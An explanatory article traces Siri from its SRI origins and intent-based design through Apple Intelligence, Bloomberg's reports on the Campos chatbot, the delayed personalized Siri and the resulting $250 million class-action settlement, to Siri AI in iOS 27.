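# Apple's Siri chatbot, from the Campos report to Siri AI in iOS 27

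## What was Siri, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

In January 2026, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to replace Siri, the voice assistant on its phones and computers, with a chatbot code-named Campos. Apple (2026) announced the new assistant as Siri AI on 8 June. The company released it on 14 September as a beta, a version the public can use while testing continues, with iOS 27, that year's iPhone operating system.

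A chatbot is a program that holds an open-ended conversation, in text or speech, and keeps track of earlier turns. Siri had talked to its users since 2011, but 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly replacing Siri interface with actual chatbot experience for iOS 27* quotes Gurman's report as describing Campos as "the company's first artificial intelligence chatbot". The description is fair because classic Siri, which remains on older devices and wherever Siri AI is off, is a command system. It matches each request to one on a list that Apple's engineers wrote, then runs the software for that request.

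### From SRI to the iPhone 4S

Siri came out of SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute. SRI's history page, *Siri*, traces the technology to joint work with the Swiss technical university EPFL and to CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), a project SRI led for the US military's research agency, DARPA. In 2007, SRI spun off Siri Inc., which raised $24 million in two rounds. Its app reached the iPhone 3GS on 4 February 2010, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010). Users typed or spoke a request, and the app could book a restaurant table or buy cinema tickets.

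Apple bought the company less than three months later, in April 2010. eWeek's *Apple Buys Siri, a Small Victory in Mobile Web War with Google* traced the news to a Federal Trade Commission filing of 27 April 2010 and quoted Siri co-founder Norman Winarsky, who was "very happy with the transaction". The Los Angeles Times' *Apple acquires Siri, a personal assistant application for the iPhone* (2010) also reported the commission's approval, and SRI gives the same month. These reports rule out the 2011 date that appears in some accounts. Apple then built the assistant into the iPhone 4S, which went on sale in October 2011, and withdrew the separate app. Over the next seven years it brought Siri to the iPad, the Apple Watch, the Mac and the HomePod speaker.

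### Intents and slots

In its early years, Siri did most of its processing on remote servers. According to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*, the phone sent a recording to the servers, speech-recognition software turned it into text, and a second program interpreted the text. A command-based assistant and a chatbot differ in how they do this last step.

*A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) describes three levels on which engineers sort requests to such assistants. The domain is the general area, such as films or weather. The intent is what the user wants done in that area, and must be one of a finite set. The slots are the details the action needs, which the software fills with words from the request.

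Chen, Sagar and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, described Apple's own version. With "set a timer for ten minutes", it works roughly like this (the labels are illustrative):

1. Speech recognition produces the text of the request.
2. A classifier, the "Domain Chooser", weighs the text against more than 60 domains, among them Weather, Phone, Music and Payment, and picks the one for clocks.
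3. A parser labels each word. "Set" and "timer" indicate the action, and "ten minutes" a duration.
4. A further program combines the domain and the labels into an intent, something like *create timer, duration = 10 minutes*.
5. The handler for that intent starts the countdown, and Siri gives a stock confirmation.

This design works well for timers. A request either starts the countdown or fails, the same words have the same effect each time, and the software can do only what an engineer has written a handler for.

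This approach took a lot of labour, because Apple kept adding domains and each one needed example requests that people had labelled by hand. Chen and colleagues started with about 870,000 labelled requests and looked for a way to find useful new ones with less labelling. To collect 10,000 usable examples, annotators had to label 12,800 requests with their method and 18,700 with a common alternative. The extra requests were "out of domain", meaning that the recogniser had garbled the speech or that Siri could not serve the request even in principle, such as a hotel booking on Mars. The classifier also got some ordinary requests wrong, such as "Spell volume", which resembles both a request to change the volume and a request to the dictionary.

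Other requests don't fit a flat list of slots. *Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device* (Aas, Abdelsalam and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Apple researchers on an assistant that runs on the phone, gives the example "send a message to all the attendees in my next meeting". A message intent has a slot for the recipient's name, but here the user has supplied a second request, to find the next meeting in the calendar and list the people in it. The researchers therefore replaced the list of slots with a tree, in which one request can sit inside another. They labelled about 27,000 conversations to train and test their model. It recovered the exact meaning in 62.2% of turns with trees, and in 53.5% when they flattened the same data into slots.

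Parsing a request into a tree is still not enough to produce a limerick. MacDailyNews' *How to use Apple Intelligence and ChatGPT with Siri on iPhone* (2024) includes the sample request "compose a limerick about a tiger named Terry". A parser would easily fill the slots for the action (compose), the form (a limerick) and the subject (a tiger named Terry). But there is no handler to call, because nobody can write a limerick in advance for every animal and every name. Siri's famous jokes avoided this problem because they were stock replies. Asked about the meaning of life, for example, it might answer that the evidence so far pointed to chocolate.

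Siri was also weak at conversation. Aas and colleagues give the example of a user who sets an alarm for 2 pm and then says "Call it 'study time'", and the assistant asks what it should update. They used two programs to address this. One links words such as "it" or "the bottom number" to things that the assistant has just mentioned or that are on the screen. The other rewrites a follow-up so that it makes sense alone. For example, after a question about Barack Obama's age, it changes "What about his wife?" to "How old is Barack Obama's wife".

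The parser took in little more than the latest request, the assistant's previous action and some facts about the state of the device. Aas and colleagues deliberately limited the input, arguing that a task assistant does not usually need a long history as a chatbot does. Much of that history also depends on other software, such as what is on the screen, so every change to that software could force them to rebuild the training data. This was a sensible tradeoff for alarms and messages, but the design was never going to become a chatbot through small changes.

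### What a large language model does differently

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next one. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, the model assigns a text of *n* tokens the probability

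P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the chance of one token given everything before it. Training adjusts the network until the text that people actually wrote gets a high probability. Further training, on examples and ratings of good answers, turns a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions.

The training text contains many limericks, so after a first line that ends in "Terry", the model gives more weight to words that lead towards a rhyme. The same network can also summarise a lease or explain a diagram, though nobody defined an intent for any of these tasks.

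Remembering the conversation also stops being a special problem. A chatbot puts the earlier turns before the new message and has the model continue the whole text. When the user says "call it 'study time'", the text already includes the alarm a few lines earlier. The main limit is how much text the model can process at once.

The older design does some things better. A language model produces a plausible continuation, which may be false, and it can answer the same question differently the next time. To start a timer or do anything else on a phone, a chatbot also needs other software to turn the model's output into a command and run it, so even an assistant built on a language model needs handlers of the old kind. The model can replace the domain chooser and the parser, and take on the requests that never had a handler.

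Language models were several years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but until then mostly researchers and programmers had used them. ChatGPT made one available on a free web page with a text box, where people could ask for almost anything in their own words, object to the answer and ask again. An assistant that replied to an unfamiliar question with a list of web links looked old by comparison. According to MacRumors' *A Siri Chatbot is Coming in iOS 27* (2026), a summary of Gurman's report, Apple had not planned a chatbot until the popularity of other chatbots forced its executives to reconsider.

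### Apple Intelligence and the ChatGPT hand-off

Apple first responded by building generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, into its existing operating systems. Apple (2024) introduced these features on 10 June 2024 under the name Apple Intelligence. The first set included tools that rewrite and summarise text, notification summaries, an image generator and custom emoji. Smaller models run on the device, and more demanding requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read the user's data. On the iPhone, the features required at least a 15 Pro.

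The name covers a collection of features, none of which was a chatbot in 2024. Siri did improve. Users could type to it, be understood when they stumbled over their words, refer back to the previous request and get answers to thousands of questions about how to use Apple's products. The same day, Apple promised a larger upgrade, a personalized Siri that could use personal data, read the screen and act in apps, but it did not arrive until 2026.

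Apple turned to OpenAI for open-ended questions. The two companies announced the arrangement at the same event. OpenAI (2024) named GPT-4o as the model behind it, and Apple (2024) released the feature in iOS 18.2 on 11 December 2024. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a page of terms from May 2025, explains how requests were handled. The feature was off by default. Once the user enabled it, any request that began with words like "Ask ChatGPT to" went straight to OpenAI. For every other request, Apple's software first estimated whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer. If so, Siri asked for permission, sent the request and displayed the reply itself.

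Siri's question appeared in a small pop-up. iPhone Life's *Use ChatGPT with Siri (iOS 18.2)* shows it offering a choice between ChatGPT and a web search. Users could turn the question off in the settings, though MacDailyNews adds that Siri still asked before sending a photo or file.

Users did not need a ChatGPT account. If they were not signed in to one, OpenAI received their request, any attachments and their general location, but not their IP address. Apple's terms barred OpenAI from training models on this data, and from storing it unless the law required it. If users signed in, OpenAI's ordinary policies applied instead, which allowed it to keep requests and train on them.

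ChatGPT had in effect become one more handler, and a classifier decided when to call it. This was enough for the limerick and for summarizing a lease the user had open. It didn't help with "When is Mom's flight landing?", one of Apple's examples from June 2024, because the answer was in the user's mail and only the request and its attachments went to OpenAI. Siri could access personal data, but it couldn't hold an open-ended conversation as ChatGPT could.

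### Apple's yearly calendar

Apple updates its operating systems on a fixed yearly schedule. In June it previews the next versions at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where it presented Siri AI in 2026 (Apple, *WWDC26*, 2026). App developers get a test version immediately. In 2026 Apple released a public test version in July and the finished software on 14 September (MacTrast, *Apple Announces Date for Public Release of Upcoming Software Updates*, 2026). It announced the September date at its autumn iPhone event (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026). The year before, it released its new systems on 15 September (Apple, 2025).

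Until 2025 Apple numbered its software versions in sequence, and the iPhone had reached iOS 18. Apple then began to number them by year, so software from September 2025 to September 2026 carries a 26, as iDownloadBlog's *Apple releases iOS 26, iPadOS 26, macOS 26* explains. The iPhone therefore went straight from iOS 18 to iOS 26. iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27 are the versions for the iPhone, iPad and Mac from September 2026.

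Features that Apple shows in June do not always arrive in September. Apple previewed Apple Intelligence with iOS 18, but the first features came in October 2024 with iOS 18.1, and the ChatGPT hand-off came in December. Siri AI started in English, and Apple (2026) scheduled French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. Gurman's report on Campos appeared in January 2026, four months after the release of iOS 26 and more than four months before Apple showed anyone outside the company what was in iOS 27.

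## What did Bloomberg report about Campos?

On Wednesday 21 January 2026, Gurman (2026) reported in *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* that Apple would build the chatbot into the iPhone, iPad and Mac operating systems later that year and drop the existing Siri interface. Apple's shares rose by as much as 1.7% that day on the news, and Alphabet's were up 2.6%. Alphabet owns Google, which was to supply the underlying technology.

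### The claims of 21 January

According to Gurman, Apple's code name for iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 was Rave, and its code name for macOS 27 was Fizz. Campos would be the main addition to all three, in a year when Apple otherwise wanted to fix bugs and improve performance. Apple aimed to show Campos at WWDC in June and release it in September, following its usual schedule.

Users would open Campos the way they opened classic Siri, by saying "Siri" or holding down the side button on an iPhone or iPad. They could then speak or type.

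Gurman reported that Campos would search the web, write text, generate images, summarise information and analyse uploaded files. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini assistant could already do much of this. Campos would answer questions about the world using a feature called World Knowledge Answers, which writes a summary of web pages with citations.

Campos would also have access to the rest of the device. 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple gives existing chatbots less of this access. Campos would analyse open windows and the screen's contents, then act on them or suggest a command. It would find files, songs, calendar events and text messages, change settings, make phone calls, set timers and launch the camera. Classic Siri could already do several of these things. Gurman put more emphasis on Apple's own apps, including Mail, Music, Podcasts, TV, Photos and Xcode, which developers use to write software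 for Apple devices. For example, a user could ask Siri to find a photo from a description, then crop it and change its colours. Someone reading email could ask Siri to write a message to a friend about plans in the calendar. Campos might also replace Spotlight, the search function on Apple's devices.

Some summaries of the article, including one from MacRumors the same day, list help with coding among the chatbot's abilities, but Gurman's list does not include it. He mentioned only that Siri would work inside Xcode, which makes help with coding a reasonable guess.

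Apple would design the interface, and Google's Gemini team would develop a custom underlying model as part of a deal worth roughly $1 billion a year. Apple was building Campos so that it could replace the model later. It had also tested the chatbot with Chinese models, which Gurman took as a sign that it planned to offer Campos in China.

Apple had not decided how much Campos should remember about its users. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations and personal details when it answers a new question. Apple was considering sharply limiting this kind of memory in Campos to protect privacy.

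Gurman also reported that Apple's staff were testing Campos in a separate app, much like the ChatGPT app, but that the company did not plan to offer it to customers. *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri*, a same-day post on John Gruber's Apple blog Daring Fireball, welcomed the move to chat largely because users of classic Siri could never go back to an earlier exchange, something Gruber did in ChatGPT almost every day. Without an app, it was unclear where Apple would put old conversations.

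### Two upgrades in one year

Campos was the second of two Siri upgrades Apple had planned for 2026. The first, personalized Siri, was promised in June 2024 and would arrive in iOS 26.4, a spring update to the existing software. The table compares the two as Gurman described them on 21 January. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| | Personalized Siri | Campos |
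|---|---|---|
| Software | iOS 26.4 | iOS 27, iPadOS 27, macOS 27 |
| Planned release | Spring 2026 | September 2026 |
| Interface | Same as classic Siri | Chat, by voice or text |
| Main additions | Use of personal data and on-screen content, better web search | Sustained conversation, file analysis, image generation, work inside Apple's apps |
| Google-developed model | Apple Foundation Models version 10, with 1.2 trillion parameters | Apple Foundation Models version 11, "comparable to Gemini 3" |
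| Servers | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Possibly Google's, still under discussion |

If Apple had kept to this plan, iPhone owners would have used personalized Siri in the old interface for about six months before the chatbot replaced it.

### What the sourcing can support

Gurman attributed all this to "people familiar with the plan", who asked him not to name them because the plans were private. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment. Reuters' *Apple to revamp Siri as a built-in chatbot*, a story about Gurman's article, notes that Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters. Apple rarely discusses unreleased products, so its silence is not evidence for or against the story.

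The word "people" indicates more than one source, but readers could not tell how many there were, what jobs they had, or whether they had used the software or only heard about it. Sources like these can establish what some people close to the project understood the plan to be in January, but not that Apple would carry it out, because Apple had announced nothing and could still change the plan.

According to Gurman's sources, Apple was already testing Campos in an app on 21 January. They also said Apple planned a September release and did not intend to offer the app to customers, but Apple could have changed those plans even if the sources described them correctly. Gurman reported that Apple was still weighing its options on memory and the use of Google's servers.

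9to5Mac, MacRumors and Reuters repeated the story the same day, but they were all summarising Gurman and added no evidence. Apple and Google confirmed their partnership in January, which gave some support to the reported Google connection. Bloomberg's article also quoted an interview that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave to Tom's Guide in June 2025. Federighi said Apple didn't want to send users "off into some chat experience", which, if anything, made the new plan harder to believe. Daring Fireball complained that Bloomberg hadn't linked to the interview, and Bloomberg had added the link by the next morning.

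Gurman's record is another reason to take the article seriously. iDrop News' *Siri’s Next Act* credits him with being first to predict that personalized Siri would miss iOS 18.4 and first to report that Apple was looking to Google for help, though it acknowledges that he "doesn't get everything right". A small example is the code name, which he gave as "Campos" in January but as "Campo" by 11 February and again in March.

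### Revisions from January to March

Gurman wrote about Siri again on 25 January in Power On, his weekly newsletter. MacRumors' *Here's When Apple Plans to Unveil a New Siri* (2026) gives his schedule for personalized Siri, with demonstrations in the second half of February, a test version the same month, and a public release in March or early April. He expected the Campos model to be "competitive with Gemini 3" and "significantly more capable" than the one behind the spring upgrade. He had already given the version numbers and the comparison with Gemini 3 four days earlier. Thurrott's *Gurman Details Schedule for Siri’s Transformation* (2026) reports a more useful detail from the newsletter, that Apple was rebuilding Siri from scratch for Campos, with a new architecture and interface.

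On 21 January, Gurman wrote that both upgrades would include World Knowledge Answers. By 25 January, according to Saleem's *Apple To Unveil The Revamped, Gemini-Backed Siri In February 2026* (2026), Gurman was reporting that Apple had scaled back the feature, along with an AI overhaul of its Safari browser. iClarified's *Apple Overhauls AI Strategy With Google Partnership and Two New Siri Upgrades* (2026) explains that Apple preferred to put Siri into its core apps rather than build separate AI features. Yet in February, Apple's test software contained a web search tool that produced a summary with links, so the idea had survived in some form.

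On 11 February, three weeks after first describing the two-stage plan, Gurman (2026) reported in *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* that personalized Siri had run into trouble in testing, and that Apple might hold some features back until iOS 26.5 in May or iOS 27 in September. He treated the decision to run the chatbot on Google's servers as settled, whereas in January the companies had only been discussing it. He again described the standalone app, now as a way for users to manage earlier conversations, but did not yet write that Apple would release it. He warned that the plans "may change further".

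On 24 March, Gurman reversed the January claim about the app. The Star's *Apple plans AI reboot with Siri app, new look and ‘Ask Siri’* (2026), a Malaysian newspaper's reprint of his article, describes a dedicated Siri app that Apple was testing for the iPhone, iPad and Mac and planned to release later that year. The app would show past conversations as a list or a grid. Users could search them, pin favourites, attach documents and photos, and switch in and out of a voice mode. Apple was also working to replace Spotlight with Siri, which had been only a possibility in January. An "Ask Siri" option in the menus of Apple's apps would send selected text or other content into a new conversation.

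MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026) concluded that Apple's plans had changed, and added that it had never been clear how a chatbot would work without an app. One reader commented that Gurman had more likely been wrong. The articles don't show which is right. A change of plan is plausible, because Apple had been testing the app all along and only had to decide to release it. It is equally possible that the January sources worked on one part of the project and did not know what Apple intended for the rest.

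The March article also reported that many people involved in the work believed most of the features promised in 2024 would not be ready until the autumn. Those features and the chatbot would therefore reach users together in iOS 27, rather than in two stages as planned.

### The last reports before WWDC

Later articles mostly added detail. On 29 March, Gurman described "Extensions", a way to add other companies' AI services to Siri, and called it "a marketplace of sorts", according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026). In late April, Bloomberg reported that the iPhone's Camera app would get a Siri mode.

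The fullest account of the interface appeared on 12 May. It confirmed the dedicated app, seven weeks after Gurman had first reversed himself on it. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Getting Major Siri Redesign With Chat Interface and Dedicated App* (2026) describes how a request would look on the iPhone:

1. The user says "Siri" or presses the side button, and a pill-shaped animation appears in the Dynamic Island, the small display area around the front camera.
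2. The answer appears on a transparent card.
3. A swipe on the card opens a conversation that resembles a thread in Apple's Messages app, with smaller cards for things like the weather, notes and appointments.

A swipe down from the top centre of the screen would open a "Search or Ask" bar in any app. The bar would use Siri by default, but users could press it to choose ChatGPT or Google's Gemini assistant instead.

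Five days later, Gurman partly answered the question about memory. iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App With Auto-Deleting Chats in iOS 27* (2026), a summary of his 17 May newsletter, describes a setting that would delete old conversations automatically. The broader question in January was how much Siri could learn about a user from past conversations and apply to new ones. The setting would limit how long conversations last, but it doesn't settle what Siri may do with them before they are deleted.

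The sourcing was stronger by the end of May. *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026), published on 28 May, contains Bloomberg's own illustrations of the new interface and app, based on unnamed people and "information viewed by Bloomberg". The phrase is vague, but it means the journalists had seen some material themselves, whereas the January article cited only what people had told Gurman.

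On 5 June, three days before WWDC, iClarified's *Apple May Require a Waitlist for New Siri Features in iOS 27* (2026) relayed a report that Apple might limit access to some of the new features at first. According to the same report, conversations would sync between a user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple announced Siri AI with its own app on 8 June, as Kahney reported that day in *Siri gets major redesign with chat interface and dedicated app* (2026).

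## Why was the Siri promised in 2024 late, and what did the delay cost Apple?

Apple first promised a more capable Siri on 10 June 2024, almost exactly two years before it announced Siri AI. MacRumors' *Siri Lawsuit* (2026) lists the features planned for this personalized Siri. "Personal context" would let Siri find answers in the user's mail, messages and calendar. "Onscreen awareness" would let it understand and act on what was on the display. Siri would also carry out actions within and across apps. In Apple's demonstration, the presenter asked when her mother's flight would land and then what they had planned for lunch, and Siri found both answers in her data.

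A year later, Craig Federighi explained in TechRadar's *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* why this had looked feasible. He says that in 2024 Apple was already building language models that run on the device, Private Cloud Compute for harder requests, and an index that lets software search a user's data by meaning. It seemed possible to build a better Siri on the same foundation. Apple did deliver the other features it demonstrated that June, such as the writing tools and a better photo search.

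Apple then used the promised Siri to sell phones, promoting it in advertisements and videos when the iPhone 16 came out in September 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026). PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes one of them, titled "More Personal Siri". In it, the actor Bella Ramsey sees someone waving at a business event and gets the person's name from Siri, which nobody who bought the phone could do.

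On 7 March 2025, Apple announced that it was delaying the features indefinitely (MacTech, 2026). It also withdrew the advertisements, which had been running for months. At WWDC in June, Federighi said the work needed more time, and Fortune's *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025) notes that he gave no firm date.

### The hybrid design

In an interview that same month, which iClarified summarised, Federighi said Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's underlying architecture. He gave more detail at a staff meeting in August 2025, in remarks that Bloomberg obtained and iClarified quotes. He said Apple had started with a "hybrid architecture", which joined Siri's existing command system to new language models. The team realised this "wasn't going to get us to Apple quality", so Apple switched to a single new architecture for everything Siri does.

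Federighi's quoted remarks don't explain what went wrong where the two systems met, but an example suggests part of the difficulty. A user might ask when Mom's flight lands and then say "set an alarm for an hour before that". The command system can set alarms reliably, but the landing time is in an email that only the language model has processed. Other software must detect that the request needs both systems, split it correctly and pass the landing time to the command system. Classic Siri rarely faced such requests because it could do little with personal data, but personalized Siri was supposed to handle them routinely.

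Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave journalists his account of the delay after WWDC in June 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him at length, and TechRadar, which also attended, quotes many of the same words. Rockwell said that in 2025 Apple had built a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling, which lets a language model trigger actions in other software. "We had it working", he said, but the team felt that it fell short of the experience they wanted. They chose another design they had, which required much more extensive changes.

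Federighi and Rockwell both describe an add-on to classic Siri that Apple abandoned for a full rebuild, but they give different reasons. Federighi said this hybrid could not reach the necessary quality, so Apple had to drop it. Rockwell made the delay sound more like a choice between a version that worked and a better one. Both accounts can be true, since software can work in a demonstration and still fail too often for a product on tens of millions of phones, but neither man gave a failure rate or any other measurement. Federighi's explanation is probably more reliable because he was talking to staff, some of whom knew how well the hybrid worked, while Rockwell was presenting a new product to the press.

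Neither account establishes how much of this software existed in September 2024, when the advertisements began. That question mattered a good deal in court.

### The slip of early 2026

Federighi also told staff in August 2025 that the rebuild had "given us the results we needed" and would allow a bigger upgrade than Apple had announced. But by late March 2026, Gurman reported that most of the features would probably miss iOS 26.4, the spring update planned for them, and arrive in iOS 27 instead.

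Court papers from that spring fit his reporting. On 5 May 2026, lawyers suing Apple over the delay wrote that the company "anticipates delivering" more of the Siri features in future software updates, so those features were still missing. Apple had set no public deadline for personalized Siri more specific than 2026, and MacRumors reported in May that Tim Cook still expected it that year. Apple released the features and the chatbot together as Siri AI on 14 September. By then, people who had bought an iPhone 16 in its first week had waited almost two years.

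It is unclear which design the iOS 26.4 version used. Federighi's remarks in August 2025 suggest it already used the new architecture, but Gurman reported in January that Apple was rebuilding Siri from scratch for Campos. Apple may have rebuilt Siri twice, or the two men may have been describing one long project at different stages. Rockwell did not mention the second delay in the remarks that 9to5Mac published.

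### Landsheft v. Apple

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California on 19 March 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay. The filing date comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson, Danitz and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action*. The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) and The Next Web both wrongly date the lawsuit to 2024.

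Seven related suits followed, and the lawyers combined them in July 2025 into a complaint of more than 200 pages. It had 69 named plaintiffs and 54 claims under the consumer protection laws of nearly every state. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple had advertised a fully working Siri that did not yet exist, and that they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known. They cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature.

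In September 2025, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that its marketing was not misleading because it had said from the start that Apple Intelligence would arrive over time and had already delivered more than 20 of the features. It also argued that the plaintiffs had not properly shown that they relied on the Siri advertisements, and that people buy new iPhones for many other reasons.

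The argument about reliance was probably Apple's better one, because it is hard to show how many of the tens of millions of buyers chose the phone for Siri. A general statement that features will arrive over time does little to inform a buyer who has seen an advertisement in which Siri already works. Some buyers clearly did choose the phone for Siri, including a reader who commented on MacRumors' August article *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) that they had upgraded from an iPhone 13 Pro because Apple was advertising a new and useful Siri. No judge ruled on these arguments, because the two sides settled first.

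### When did Apple settle?

According to Clarkson and colleagues' motion, Apple and the plaintiffs reached an agreement in principle late on 8 December 2025, during a second day of talks with a retired judge as mediator. They told the court on 18 December. The Washington Times (2026) also reports that Apple agreed in December, and adds that the full terms became public in May. The Daily Record incorrectly dates the settlement to a Tuesday in May 2026.

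The parties then spent months on the details, while the plaintiffs' lawyers checked that the deal was fair by reviewing more documents from Apple and interviewing one of its employees. In March 2026 the parties needed a third day of mediation to resolve the remaining disputes. The final agreement is dated 5 May 2026, and they filed it the same day. Apple's agreement in principle to pay its customers came six weeks before the Campos report, and before the second delay.

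Apple admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement quoted by Tom's Guide, it said the settlement resolves claims about "the availability of two additional features". Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval on 17 July. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) makes no finding about whether Apple broke the law. Five of the plaintiffs had objected that some buyers' claims were worth far more than others', and wanted the court to divide the buyers into groups. Wise disagreed because she thought the missing features had the same value on every eligible phone.

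The settlement covers US residents who bought one of these phones in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, other than to resell it:

- iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max
- iPhone 16, 16 Plus, 16 Pro, 16 Pro Max or 16e

That comes to about 37 million phones. Claimants must also state that they bought the phone expecting a Siri feature of this kind and did not receive it.

### What was the missing Siri worth?

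The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Steven Gaskin, a survey expert, and Colin Weir, an economist, to put a price on the missing features. Gaskin used choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between versions of a product that differ in features and price. Their choices show how much extra they would pay for each feature. He estimated that an iPhone with "an AI Enhanced Siri" could sell for 5.5% more than the same phone with "Basic Siri".

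Weir applied this to Apple's sales figures. The average eligible phone had cost about $1,110, so the premium came to $61.06 per phone, or about $2.26 billion for all 37 million. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, which is roughly 11% of that total and about 0.6% of the approximately $41 billion buyers had paid for the phones.

The plaintiffs had a good reason to accept so much less. Gaskin's survey priced the feature as if it would never arrive, but Apple still planned to deliver it in a free update. Apple argued that the damages would disappear once it did. Clarkson and colleagues acknowledged the risk and cited a case against Hewlett-Packard in which a judge refused to let buyers sue as a group, partly because a software update had since given them what they paid for. If the lawsuit had continued past September 2026, Apple could have pointed to Siri AI and made the same argument. But an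 owner who replaced an iPhone 16 before then would never have had the promised feature on that phone.

How much each claimant receives depends on how many people claim. The lawyers' fees, of up to $70 million, come out of the fund first, along with about $6 million in other costs. TidBITS (2026), a newsletter for Apple users, calculated that this leaves just under $174 million. The standard payment is $25 per phone, but it rises or falls with the number of valid claims, up to a limit of $95:

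payment per phone = $174 million ÷ number of phones claimed for, or $95 if that is lower

The $61 row below applies the same formula, and the others are TidBITS' figures.

| Phones claimed for | Share of eligible phones | Payment per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million | 5% | $95 |
| 2.8 million | about 8% | $61 |
| 7 million | 19% | $25 |
| 37 million | 100% | Less than $5 |

In November 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably get at least $61 per phone, based on early participation (MacRumors, 21 November). *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) gives the exact figure as $61.06, the full overpayment Weir had calculated. The fund covers 11% of the estimated damages and can pay claimants in full only because most owners never claim.

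The final payment could well be higher. In three earlier class actions against Apple that the lawyers used for comparison, 2.6% to 3.6% of eligible customers filed claims. TidBITS also cites a Federal Trade Commission study that found a 3% claim rate when administrators notify people by email, which is how most owners hear about this settlement. At such rates, every claimant would receive the full $95. In July, however, both sides told Wise that payments were unlikely to reach that limit because they expected their notices to reach so many people. None of the money can go back to Apple. Any leftover money that the parties can't practically distribute to claimants goes to a recipient the court approves.

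Owners have until 21 December 2026 to claim. Wise moved the final approval hearing forward from September 2027 to 24 February. If she approves the settlement then, payments will follow 60 days after it takes effect, though an appeal would delay them.

### Advertising regulators and shareholders

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for the US advertising industry, also examined Apple's marketing. It found that Apple's description of Apple Intelligence as "available now" gave the impression that the new Siri was available when the phones went on sale. The division is not a court and took no part in the lawsuit, although Tom's Guide describes it as siding with the plaintiff. The plaintiffs cited the division's finding in their complaint, which helped them answer Apple's argument that it had always promised to release the features over time. In late November 2026, MacRumors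 reported that Apple also faced a review by a Korean regulator over its advertising of AI on the iPhone 16.

Shareholders have also sued Apple. In June 2025, Eric Tucker filed a proposed class action alleging that Apple's false statements about personalized Siri had hurt its share price. The May 2026 motion lists two shareholder cases over the delay that the consumer settlement does not resolve. One is a securities class action in the name of a police pension fund in Coral Springs, Florida. The other is a derivative action, in which shareholders sue on behalf of the company, usually over the conduct of its directors or executives. Any payment to shareholders would be in addition to the $250 million consumer settlement.

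## Why did Apple change its mind about chatbots?

In June 2025, a year before Apple announced Siri AI, its executives gave a series of interviews explaining why the company had no chatbot. Craig Federighi, the head of software, and Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, did two of them together. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern With Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak* (2025) dates the Wall Street Journal interview to 10 June. The other, a joint interview with Tom's Guide and TechRadar, was online by the early hours of 11 June, when Levytam (2025) wrote about it in *WWDC 2025 Interview*.

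### What Apple said in 2025

Federighi told TechRadar that when the promised Siri features failed to appear, people asked what had happened to Apple's chatbot. "That was never the goal, and it remains not our primary goal", he said.

Joswiak was blunter with the Journal. "There's no destination, there's no app called Apple Intelligence", he said, in remarks that AppleInsider, an Apple news site, published in full. Apple wanted AI to improve ordinary features so smoothly that people might not notice they were using it. Anyone who wanted a chatbot could reach ChatGPT through Siri. Federighi added that nobody asked why Apple had not built its own Amazon or YouTube.

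This position is reasonable because a chatbot's empty text box gives the user no hint of what to type. Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) gives the example of Live Translation, which offers to translate when a message arrives in a language the user doesn't speak. The user doesn't need to know that a model can translate, or how to ask it to. The translation also appears in the same app as the message, so the user doesn't have to copy text into another app and back.

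A narrow feature also carries less risk than open-ended conversation. A translation tool can get a sentence wrong, but people don't ask it for advice when their marriage is ending. Federighi did not make this argument in 2025. When Tom's Guide asked him about people who used chatbots as therapists, he said this was "a reasonable thing to do" but not the main thing Apple had set out to build. Narrow features can also fail badly. Apple had already shut down its news summaries after they produced false headlines, including one about a murder suspect shooting himself.

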